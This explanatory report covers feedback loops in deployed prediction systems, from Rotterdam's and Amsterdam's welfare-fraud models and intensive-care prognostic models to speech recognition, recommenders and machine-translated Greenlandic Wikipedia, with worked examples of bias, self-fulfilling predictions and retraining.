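Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city's account of the project, acknowledges that almost all past investigations had started with a signal, such as a tip from a resident. Between 50 and 60 percent of the cases in the project's early data involved unlawful payments, which include honest mistakes. Random samples had put the true rate among recipients at between 10 and 25 percent.

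This made early tests look much too good. Of the 500 previously investigated people whom one version of the model ranked highest, 90 percent had received unlawful payments. The city then tried a later version on current recipients. It investigated 151 people chosen at random from the 1,000 highest scorers and 101 chosen at random from all recipients, without telling investigators which group each person was in. The investigators stopped or reclaimed payments in 40.4 percent of the high-scoring cases and 30.7 percent of the cases in the random sample of all recipients.

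That difference could be due to chance. The evidence was stronger that the model could find people whose benefits the city would stop altogether. The city did this in 22.5 percent of the high-scoring cases and 8.9 percent of the random ones. It concluded that the model worked. Without the random group, it would not have known that it would also have stopped or reclaimed payments for 3 in 10 ordinary recipients.

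Unexpectedly, the high scorers selected in the trial were also more likely than the random group to have left welfare for work or study before the investigation (8 percent against 3 percent). Gemeente Rotterdam suggested that the model might also be predicting who would soon find a job, and worried about sending fraud investigators to people it ought to encourage.

Investigations had also affected the data in less obvious ways. An early version of the model learned that people living outside Rotterdam often received unlawful payments. But only city residents were eligible, so investigators had probably entered those addresses after discovering where the recipients really lived. The project team fixed this by reconstructing what the city had known before each investigation.

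The city retrained the model every year on data that included cases the model had selected, so a feedback loop was possible. Everyone in the high-scoring group had been investigated before, compared with 41 percent of all recipients. For 88 percent of that group, an earlier investigation had apparently found nothing. One would expect this pattern if one investigation made another more likely, but the figures don't show whether the earlier investigations raised people's scores.

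The later model's training data also had too few young people. Lighthouse Reports found only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age was the model's most important input, and younger people got higher scores. Lighthouse also changed one input at a time and found that the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. Lighthouse could not tell whether women had more errors, because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations. Some of the checks in the training data were random, but Lighthouse did not know which.

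Rotterdam's court of audit, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *Gekleurde technologie* that the model could produce biased results and had too few safeguards. The city suspended the model in 2021, after its own tests found bias that it could not remove. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) later advised cities that use such models to combine them with random samples and selection by experts to break feedback loops, in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*. Rotterdam had combined random checks with other methods, which suggests that how a city uses the random cases matters as much as having them. It can weight them properly or keep them separate to test the model.

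### Why Amsterdam stopped its experiment

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that screened new benefit applications. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an official description of the system, the model used 15 data points, and staff made the final decision. The city left out nationality, gender and age, consulted outside experts and gave journalists access to the model.

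Amsterdam's welfare model learned from 3,400 past investigations, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports. A model trained on such data gives ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Suppose a pattern of assets and addresses is 1.5 times as common in applications that need investigation as in those that don't. If half of all applications need investigation, an application with this pattern has a 60 percent chance of needing it, which is above the model's threshold of 0.56. If only 7 percent need investigation, the chance is about 10 percent.

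The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found the opposite pattern, with more mistakes against women and Dutch nationals.

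Developers then reweighted the training data. Among cases that needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among cases that didn't need investigation. In tests, this evened out wrongful flags between the two groups. But it did not make the 3,400 investigations more representative of ordinary applicants, which is what weights based on the chance of selection are meant to do.

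In 2023 the city used the revised model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have reduced the number of people flagged, but found the reversal harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, because each group was only a part of the sample. The pilot ended before the city could retrain the model on its results, so feedback from retraining can't explain the reversal.

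The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 and later said he would have found such a biased system very difficult to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too.

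Amsterdam could also learn little about the errors that Smart Check missed. Staff processed unflagged applications as usual and could send one for investigation only if they noticed something wrong. Fully investigating a random sample of these applications would have given the city a better estimate of the errors that both the model and the staff had missed.

Even a random sample of applicants leaves out people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find them instead. Investigations may increase their number, because audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for, as Elzayn and colleagues note.

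## Hospital predictions that change the outcomes they predict

Random checks are less useful for predictions about patients than for tax returns, because doctors may act on a prediction before the outcome occurs. Hospitals usually learn what happened to every patient, including those a model rated as hopeless, but the outcome partly reflects the treatment that followed the prediction. A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it prevents the predicted outcome, and self-fulfilling if acting on it makes that outcome happen, as when a long prison sentence given because of a high risk score makes a person more likely to reoffend.

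### A refused treatment and an answered alarm

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of each. The self-fulfilling prediction concerns ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. ECMO takes up a lot of resources and can cause serious complications, so a hospital might offer it only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. Suppose a model fitted to records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital then refuses them ECMO, and they die. When it retrains the model in 2025, their predicted chance of survival falls to 0 percent.

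Of 100 such patients, 9 used to survive despite a prediction of death. Under the new policy all 100 die, so the prediction is always right. Even if better equipment could now save 30 of them, the hospital would not find out, because it no longer treats anyone like them. It can't find the mistake by reviewing individual deaths either, because it can't tell the patients it could have saved from those who would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can be self-fulfilling without changing the outcome, for instance when doctors withdraw treatment from someone who would have died even with it.

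An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can make a self-defeating prediction. It warns doctors that a patient is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not fall that low.

Suppose that without the alarm, 40 of every 100 patients with certain warning signs would go into shock, compared with 10 of every 100 other patients. The alarm prompts early treatment, which reduces the 40 to 10. Both groups now have a 10 percent rate of shock in the records, so a model retrained on them predicts a 10 percent risk for patients with the signs. If the alarm sounds only when the predicted risk is above 20 percent, it does not sound for the next 100 patients with the signs, and 40 of them go into shock.

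*Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* analyses how the same thing can happen when a hospital replaces an old score with a new one. Developers fit the new score to patients whom the old score helped to protect, and the hospital then removes that protection when it drops the old score.

### Why good accuracy is no reassurance

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when a model can harm patients and still look accurate. In its main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves the treatment for patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose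 the treatment. These are the patients radiotherapy helped, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

To put numbers on this, let there be 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure accuracy by the AUC, which is here the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. For two groups it simplifies to

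AUC = ½ × (share of survivors who had slow tumours + share of deaths among patients with fast tumours).

When the hospital treated everyone, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow tumours and 60 of the 100 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 20 more patients with fast tumours die, so 60 of the 80 survivors have slow tumours and 80 of the 120 patients who die have fast ones. The extra deaths raise the AUC to 0.71 and make the model look more accurate.

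Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove the general result for a simple setting. A hospital that used to treat everyone or no one now treats only one of two groups defined by the model, so only one group's treatment changes. The mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never does harm and goes to the patients with better prospects, either the weaker group loses it or the stronger group gains it. Any effect on survival then widens the gap between the groups, which raises both shares in the formula. A higher AUC therefore shows that the gap has grown, but not whether the stronger group is doing better or the weaker group is doing worse.

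To tell the difference, the hospital must consider whom it treated before and whom it treats now. The table gives the answer for each case in this setting.

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best prospects | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with the best prospects | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
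| Patients at the highest risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at the highest risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The sepsis alarm belongs in the last row if doctors gave no early treatment before it was introduced. If equal numbers of patients have and lack the warning signs, its AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.50, no better than chance, because the alarm prompts early treatment that prevents shock. The share of shock cases that come without a warning rises from 10 of 50 to 10 of 20. A hospital that looked only at these figures might switch the alarm off.

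This makes the evidence on real alarms harder to interpret. According to Liu, Raji and colleagues, an outside test of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model found that it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospital patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the same test to explain that poor accuracy can have a good cause. But the model may also be bad, and accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

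A model's accuracy on past patients doesn't help either, because the proof holds for both accurate and inaccurate models. In calculations with invented patients and treatment effects of ordinary size, some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and their models use many features, so the table can't be applied to them mechanically.

Another common check is calibration, which means that among patients given a 40 percent chance of survival, about 40 percent survive. In the radiotherapy example, the prediction of 40 percent for fast-growing tumours would be too high once only 20 percent survived, and an alert hospital would notice. But some predictions also stop fitting when a model improves care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if it changed no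 one's treatment or changed it only where the treatment has no effect. They criticise American and European drug regulators for planning to monitor mainly how well models predict.

### What retraining does to the model

Retraining, a common response when a model's predictions become less accurate, can worsen both the predictions and the decisions based on them. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with the records of 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10 percent of whom died. They assumed that doctors who trust a wrong prediction of death give the patient only palliative care, and that the patient then dies. The wrong prediction is then treated as correct in the next round of training.

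The simulated model at first wrongly flagged 20 percent of the patients who would have survived. When doctors trusted every prediction, this share grew with each update, while the AUC stayed about the same. In a simplified version, the model flags 200 of 1,000 patients who would survive with treatment, and they die, leaving 800 recorded survivors. If the hospital resets the cutoff to flag 20 percent of recorded survivors, the model flags another 160, or 360 of every 1,000 patients the hospital could save. After the next round the figure is 488. The AUC doesn't change because the model still ranks patients in the same order.

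In Adam and colleagues' year-by-year simulation, a model fitted to the earliest years and never updated did better than one updated every year with the contaminated data. Fitting the model only to the latest year was among the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it for keeping up with changes in a hospital's records. Keeping all the old data slowed the damage, and so did doctors' scepticism about the predictions. The simulation is pessimistic because it assumes that every wrongly flagged patient dies. In a follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), the same researchers stress that hospitals still need to update their models to keep up with changes in patients and policies.

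Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the opposite case, in which warnings save lives. They used data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems and set each model to catch 90 percent of deaths. Even if only 5 percent of a model's correct warnings prevented a death, retraining it once lowered its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, from 0.44 to 0.27. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect 1 percent of the patients the model correctly rated as safe, and that these patients would die. Such deaths have few warning signs, which may explain part of the drop in specificity.

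One model can also spoil the data for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model to prevent acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the data for a later mortality model, 404 followed a kidney injury, and an effective kidney model prevented up to 185 of those deaths in the simulation. The mortality model's training data then included patients who looked very ill but survived for reasons the data did not record. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the published study found that mortality models lost 9 to 39 percent of their specificity after one retraining, and 8 to 15 percent after a hospital had used a kidney model.

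*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much retraining would degrade CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. The researchers asked clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts, and the clinicians disagreed with 34. The simulation that best matched the real system assumed that 10 percent of correct warnings saved the patient. The study found that each retraining of CHARTwatch would lower the AUC by less than 2 percent, although the losses would add up. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, the AUC fell by 9.5 percent after one retraining, even with half as many successful warnings. The damage evidently depends on the hospital and the assumptions, and the smaller estimate is closer to actual practice.

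Colacci and colleagues suggest that hospitals leave out patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, because the alert may have saved them. This can overcorrect. In the sepsis example, it would remove the 90 patients with warning signs who stayed well and keep the 10 who went into shock, so the signs would seem to lead to shock every time. Leaving out everyone who had an alert would avoid that error but remove all the patients with the signs. Vaid and colleagues tested leaving out patients whose doctors had acted on a warning, and separately tested recording whether doctors had acted as an extra feature. Both methods helped, but neither fully repaired the models.

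### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of models that change their own data. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using it. Ordinary machine learning treats this distribution as fixed. Here each retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous one produced:

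θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θₜ).

The loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it produces is no higher than any other model's loss would be on the data that model would produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general neither property implies the other.

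Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same formula can describe patients. Half of them have a good sign (x = 1) and half a bad one (x = −1). The model predicts a survival chance of 0.5 + θx, and the real chance is

0.5 + μx + εθx,

where μ is the sign's own effect and ε is the strength of the doctors' response. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, 30 percent of patients with the bad sign survive if doctors treat everyone alike. A model that learns this predicts 30 percent, doctors do less for these patients, and survival drops to 25 percent. Retraining lowers the prediction to 25 percent and survival to 23.75 percent. The process converges on θ = μ/(1 − ε), where the model predicts 23.3 percent and 23.3 percent survive.

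The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). It predicts 10 percent survival for these patients, and 20 percent survive. Its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because it pushes survival rates closer to 0 or 100 percent, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Patients with the good sign gain as much as those with the bad sign lose. But patients with the bad sign would do better than under either model if doctors never saw a prediction. If the loss counts only prediction errors, even the optimal model can be a bad one to use.

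Retraining is sure to settle down if changing the model changes the data little enough. In symbols, the condition is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the distribution of cases can shift when θ changes by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ, which gives it a clear minimum, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is one half, ten retrainings shrink the distance about a thousandfold. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and optimal models are close when the model has little effect on the data.

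If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, if the hospital retrains the sepsis alarm only on the latest patients, the predicted risk falls from 40 to 10 percent, which silences the alarm, then returns to 40 percent, and the cycle repeats. This happens because the alarm has a cutoff at 20 percent, so a small change in the prediction can switch treatment on or off for everyone with the warning signs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that retraining can become unstable when the data change abruptly. Cutoffs are common in medicine, but if patients' scores are spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few patients across the cutoff.

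### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

The radiotherapy model predicted how long patients would live under existing care, but the hospital needed to know how much longer they would live with radiotherapy than without it. A model that predicts outcomes under each treatment would give a 60 percent chance of survival with or without radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours. For fast-growing tumours, it would give 40 percent with radiotherapy and 20 percent without. The hospital would then keep radiotherapy for the fast-growing tumours. Such a model also makes retraining safer, because it separates a patient's risk from the effect of the doctors' response.

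The main difficulty is getting suitable data. If a hospital has given everyone radiotherapy, its records can't show what happens without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend large randomised trials of treatments, or records that contain every fact that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors give a harsh treatment mainly to stronger patients and the records don't show who was strong, the treatment will look better than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues add that the methods can require too much computing power for use at the bedside.

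### Testing a model on some patients and not others

The most convincing test of a model is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns wards or doctors access to it. If patients whose wards or doctors have access do better on average, the model helps, however accurate or inaccurate its predictions look. Before-and-after comparisons are cheaper. Liu, Raji and colleagues report one that suggests a sepsis alarm reduced deaths, but something else in the hospital may have changed at the same time.

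Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. A trial that randomises wards, with m patients in each, needs about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients as one that randomises individuals, where ρ measures the similarity. With 100 patients per ward and ρ = 0.02, that is about three times as many. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date, and that the results may not apply to other hospitals.

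A hospital can also run a smaller comparison permanently with a hold-out set. It computes scores for some randomly selected patients but doesn't show those scores to their doctors. These patients get ordinary care, so their outcomes show what happens when nobody acts on the score. The hospital can retrain the model on these outcomes and compare them with other patients' outcomes to check whether the score helps.

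Suppose 1,000 patients a year have the warning signs of sepsis and the hospital holds out 50 of them. About 20 of the 50 go into shock instead of 5, so the hold-out set leads to about 15 extra cases. Without the hold-out set, retraining could stop the model from raising the alarm for such patients, and 400 of the next 1,000 would then go into shock instead of 100. Fifty patients are enough to distinguish a risk of 40 percent from one of 10 percent, but the hospital would need more than 2,000 patients in each group to reliably distinguish 2 percent from 1 percent.

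The ethical objection to a hold-out set is that doctors owe each patient the best care they can give, and the set keeps a possibly life-saving warning from some of them. One reply is that nobody knows which patients are better off until someone has tested the score properly. In the radiotherapy example, the hold-out patients would keep a treatment that others lose. This reply fails once there is good evidence that the score saves lives. The hospital then has to argue that some patients should bear a risk to protect later ones, which is much harder to justify without their consent. It could keep the set small or use it only before a retraining. It could also exclude patients in the greatest danger, but then it would get no clean data about the patients who most need the warning.

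*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that, instead of withholding scores, developers could give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. They could also learn from cases where doctors had no prediction or treated a patient despite a poor one. But doctors probably ignore a poor prediction most often when a patient seems stronger than the records suggest, so these cases may make treatment look more successful than it is.

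A hold-out set removes the influence of the score but not of the doctors' own beliefs. Doctors who already consider transplant patients hopeless will refuse them ECMO whether or not they see a prediction. To find out how many of these patients could survive with ECMO, a hospital would have to give it to some of them.

### Which patients bear the harm

Withholding treatment harms patients who have poor prospects but would still benefit from it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of patients from a group that received worse care in the past. An accurate model predicts worse outcomes for them, and if doctors withhold treatment because of this prediction, the disadvantage continues. Retraining an alarm puts patients with the clearest warning signs at risk, because they are the ones the alarm used to protect.

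There is little evidence about particular groups. The examples of transplant patients refused ECMO and cancer patients refused radiotherapy are hypothetical, and the retraining simulations relied on assumptions about how doctors would respond. Doctors do use some scores in the way these examples describe. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite it as a case where a poor predicted outcome leads to less aggressive treatment, but they don't show that using the score has harmed anyone.

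A hospital could look for such harm by choosing groups of patients in advance and comparing each group's survival with and without the model, preferably in a randomised trial. It would have to include groups defined by facts the model doesn't use, because a policy can harm those groups even when results for the model's own categories show no harm.

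## How speech recognition, recommendation and translation can fail the same users repeatedly

Users whom a speech recogniser or news feed serves badly can leave, so the company that runs it often doesn't find out what happened to them. If the company trains its next version on data from the users who stayed, that version will probably serve people like those who left even worse. The company also has no record of rejections to review, because it never turned these users away.

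A speech recognition service's accuracy figures may improve when the users it serves worst leave. For example, a dictation service might get 5 percent of words wrong for 900 users and 25 percent wrong for another 100, who have an unfamiliar accent. If everyone dictates the same amount, the average error is 7 percent. If the 100 leave, the average falls to 5 percent, although the service has not improved for anyone.

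### A model of users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this loop. In each round, the company fits a model to its current users' data, and the users then decide whether to stay. The expected size of group k in the next round is

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ,

where λₖ(t) is its size now, Rₖ(t) is its average error, ν is the share of users who stay at that level of error and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

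In Hashimoto and colleagues' simplest example, the company chooses one setting, θ, for everybody. Group A needs a setting of 1 and group B needs −1, and a user's error is the squared distance between θ and the setting that user needs. The average error is lowest when θ is the average of the settings users need, which is 0 if the groups are equal in size. The share of users who stay is e^(−error), so at θ = 0 everyone has an error of 1 and 37 percent of each group stay.

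With 1,000 newcomers per group in each round, both groups could stay at 1,582 users as long as nothing disturbed the balance. A slightly larger group pulls θ towards itself and therefore keeps more of its users. Near the even split, any gap between the groups grows by about 10 percent per round as a result. The table shows what happens if group A starts with 2,000 users and group B with 1,500.

| Round | Users in A | Users in B | Error for A | Error for B | Average error |
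|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2,615 | 1,201 | 0.40 | 1.88 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 5,218 | 1,075 | 0.12 | 2.75 | 0.57 |

After 20 rounds, the average error has fallen by about 40 percent, while group B's error has more than doubled. 1,000 new people try the service in every round, so group B doesn't disappear, but only 6 percent of its users now stay for another round.

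The company also has far more users than at the start. If it had kept θ at 0, it would have ended up with about 3,160 users instead of almost 6,300, so in this example it has a commercial reason to let the loop continue. The conflict is this sharp because no single setting suits both groups.

An even split can be stable. If people left more readily, so that the share who stayed was e^(−2 × error), a gap of 100 users would shrink to about 68 in the next round. Few people in either group would stay, so both groups would consist mostly of newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers. But if the error is the distance instead of its square, the best θ jumps to the larger group's setting as soon as that group is ahead by one user. Hashimoto and colleagues show that the even split is then unstable however users respond to errors.

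The loop can also develop when one model could serve both groups well. In another of their simulations, two groups of 1,000 users started with similar, high accuracy. By chance, one group had slightly less data, and each retraining then made the model worse for that group and better for the other. After 500 rounds, hardly any of the data came from the group with less data at the start. For that group, a model fitted only to the other would be no more accurate than a coin toss.

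### Protecting a group that nobody has identified

A company could minimise the error of the worst-served group instead of the average error, but it often doesn't know its users' accents or dialects, or which groups to check. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider every way of weighting the training examples within a fixed limit, and train the model to minimise its error under the worst weighting. They prove that this worst-case error is at least as high as the error of any group above a chosen minimum size, so reducing it limits the error of every such group.

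In practice, the method minimises the average of

max(0, ℓ − η)²,

where ℓ is the error on one example and η is a threshold. Errors below the threshold count for nothing, and large ones count heavily. For instance, one version of a service might have an error of 0.1 for 90 users and 0.9 for the other 10, while another version has errors of 0.2 and 0.5. Ordinary training prefers the first version, because its average error is 0.18 instead of 0.23. With a threshold of 0.3, the new measure is 0.036 for the first version and 0.004 for the second, so it prefers the second without anyone having identified the 10 users.

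In the simulation with two groups of 1,000, this method kept accuracy at about 80 percent. In most runs with ordinary training, the losing group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with people, using a program that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained it on 366,361 tweets that an earlier study had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. They made five mixtures of the two dialects, with 10 to 90 percent African-American English, and trained one system with each method on each mixture. Then 1,000 online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with the help of one of the systems, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system.

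The researchers used these answers in their model of user departures. Worst-case training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70 to 85 percent, with a slight loss for the majority. With 100 newcomers per round, a group that keeps 70 percent of its members eventually levels off at about 333 users, while one that keeps 85 percent levels off at about 667.

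The experiment is good evidence that a different training method can make a system work better for a minority without making it much worse for the majority. It is weaker evidence about whether users leave, because nobody left. The workers answered a survey question about a short task, and the researchers had assigned them a dialect that they may not speak.

The method has other limits. It gives weight to whatever the model gets badly wrong, which may be typing errors or deliberate sabotage instead of a minority's speech. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, where the people with the highest errors may not be the groups known to suffer discrimination. It also needs some data from the people it is meant to protect, so the company has to use it before they have all left.

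### When accurate predictions still drive people away

A group can also shrink when the service makes no mistakes about it. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, the platform started with accurate information about everyone, yet the group less interested in an item fell from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. By the end, the remaining users in both groups were unusually keen on the item, so the platform's data represented neither group well.

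The outcome depended heavily on who replaced the users who left. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), a survey of how control theory can help recommender systems, gives a similar example. One group starts with 495 of 1,000 users, and its members have a 40 percent chance of getting a recommendation, compared with 50 percent for the others. Again, users who get no recommendation leave, and newcomers arrive in proportion to the current mix. If each user's recommendation is drawn afresh in each round, the group's expected share falls to about 26 percent after ten rounds and keeps falling. If half of the newcomers came from each group instead, its share would level off at about 45 percent. A platform that grows through its users' friends is therefore more exposed to this loop than one that recruits from the whole population.

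Pagan and colleagues describe a contrary case in which a feedback loop removed a measurement bias. That case also fits this explanation, because the users whose interest the platform had underestimated did not leave.

### What is known about accents

Speech recognition is the standard example of this loop, but the evidence is much stronger for its first half than for its second. Researchers have found for years that recognisers make more mistakes with minority accents. Pagan and colleagues cite a 2018 news report that Amazon's Alexa and Google Home had most trouble with Chinese and Spanish accents. The second half is the claim that misunderstood speakers then stop using the system, which makes the next version worse. Pagan and colleagues support this claim by citing Hashimoto and colleagues, who simulated users leaving.

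The second half of the loop is plausible but not inevitable. Someone who can easily type instead may give up on a voice assistant after a few failures, but a caller who can reach a bank only through an automated phone line will keep trying, and the bank will keep getting recordings of that caller's accent. To measure the loop, a company would have to follow speakers with different accents over several versions of the system, and separate those who left because of errors from those who left because of price or a better competitor.

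The problem also becomes harder to detect as a group shrinks. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that an audit cannot tell real unfairness from chance when a group is below a certain size. For instance, if a speech recogniser fails on 20 percent of a group's recordings and 10 percent of everyone else's, a test with only 50 recordings from that group could easily miss the difference. A company can avoid this by paying a fixed panel of speakers, whether or not they are customers, to test each new version.

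### Keeping small audiences on a platform

A recommender can lose a minority of its users in the same way, because people who get less relevant suggestions click less and so provide less data. De Pasquale and colleagues recommend showing users more varied items when the system's estimate of their tastes is uncertain, which is a form of exploration.

More data doesn't solve every problem, because content creators can leave too. In one of the survey's examples, a platform has two groups of 100 users and a third group of 10, and it shows each user one item. Creator 1 appeals strongly to both large groups, scoring 0.9 with each. Creator 2 scores 0.9 with the small group, 0.4 with the second group and 0.1 with the first. Creator 3 appeals to hardly anyone. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, Creator 2 reaches only 10 of the 210 users. Creators who reach fewer than about 10 percent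 of users tend to quit, so Creator 2 probably leaves. The best item left for the small group then scores 0.2.

The platform could guarantee every creator a minimum audience, but it would then have to show people Creator 3's poor work too. In this example, De Pasquale and colleagues get better results by basing each creator's guarantee on how many users would like their work, which keeps Creator 2 without promoting Creator 3.

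The survey argues that fairness can improve a platform's performance over time, but by its own numbers this doesn't always happen. The platform could make it nearly certain that Creator 2 stays by also showing this creator's work to 22 members of the second group. The scores of all 210 users would then add up to 178, compared with 182 if Creator 2 left and everyone got Creator 1. The small group would gain a great deal, but the second group would lose slightly more in total, so someone has to decide whether the small group's gain matters more.

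Such guarantees need not cost much relevance at every moment. A platform can set a target for a whole week and raise a group's scores only when it falls behind:

adjusted score = relevance + γ × shortfall,

where γ determines how strongly the platform reacts. If a group of items should get 1,000 views in ten days and has 300 after four, it is 100 behind schedule. With γ = 0.001, each of its items gets an extra 0.1. The platform can meet much of the target on days when many visitors want those items anyway.

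Choosing the target is harder. De Pasquale and colleagues describe methods that look for the policy with the best results over months, taking into account which users will stay. These methods need a reliable model of how users respond, and the survey illustrates them with simulations, not results from working platforms. It describes one of them, reinforcement learning, as promising but still largely experimental.

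### When poor translations become training data

Many people have never been able to use these systems in their own language. According to Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, over 6,000 of the world's more than 7,000 living languages lack support on mainstream devices and software, so their speakers can't produce enough data to train AI systems. Other people can fill the gap with machine translations, which developers may use to train later systems as examples of the language.

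Critics fear this has happened with Greenlandic, which has roughly 60,000 speakers. On 12 September 2025, a member of Wikimedia's language committee announced that the Greenlandic Wikipedia would close. The decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, says that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translation had often produced nonsense, which the only active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language, had to find and delete.

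Eurac Research's *Greenland* calls the result a "doom loop". Wikipedia can be one of the largest collections of Greenlandic text online, so developers who gather text from the web may train their next translation system on the errors of the last one. A small language is especially vulnerable because it has little other text. If outsiders add 900 bad pages to 100 good ones, 90 percent of the pages are bad, but the same 900 would be less than 0.1 percent of a collection with a million good pages.

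Larger Wikipedia editions also have more people to catch mistakes than the Greenlandic edition, which had one person to check the whole encyclopedia. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a project that pays translators who use language models for most of the work. An editor checked one of the project's drafts, about a French noble family, and found that the cited page of a book did not mention the family.

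The committee's decision is good evidence that the bad text existed, but not that it made later systems worse. Researchers could test that by training the same translation model with and without the articles and having Greenlandic speakers compare the translations.

There are good theoretical reasons to expect damage when models train on their own output. Suppose a regional word appears in 1 percent of sentences, and a model that matches this frequency writes 100 sentences. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the word, in which case a model trained only on those sentences can't learn it, and neither can any later model. If the process continues without new human text, the word has a 99 percent chance of eventually disappearing and a 1 percent chance of replacing its more common rival. Fresh text from speakers would prevent this by bringing the word back.

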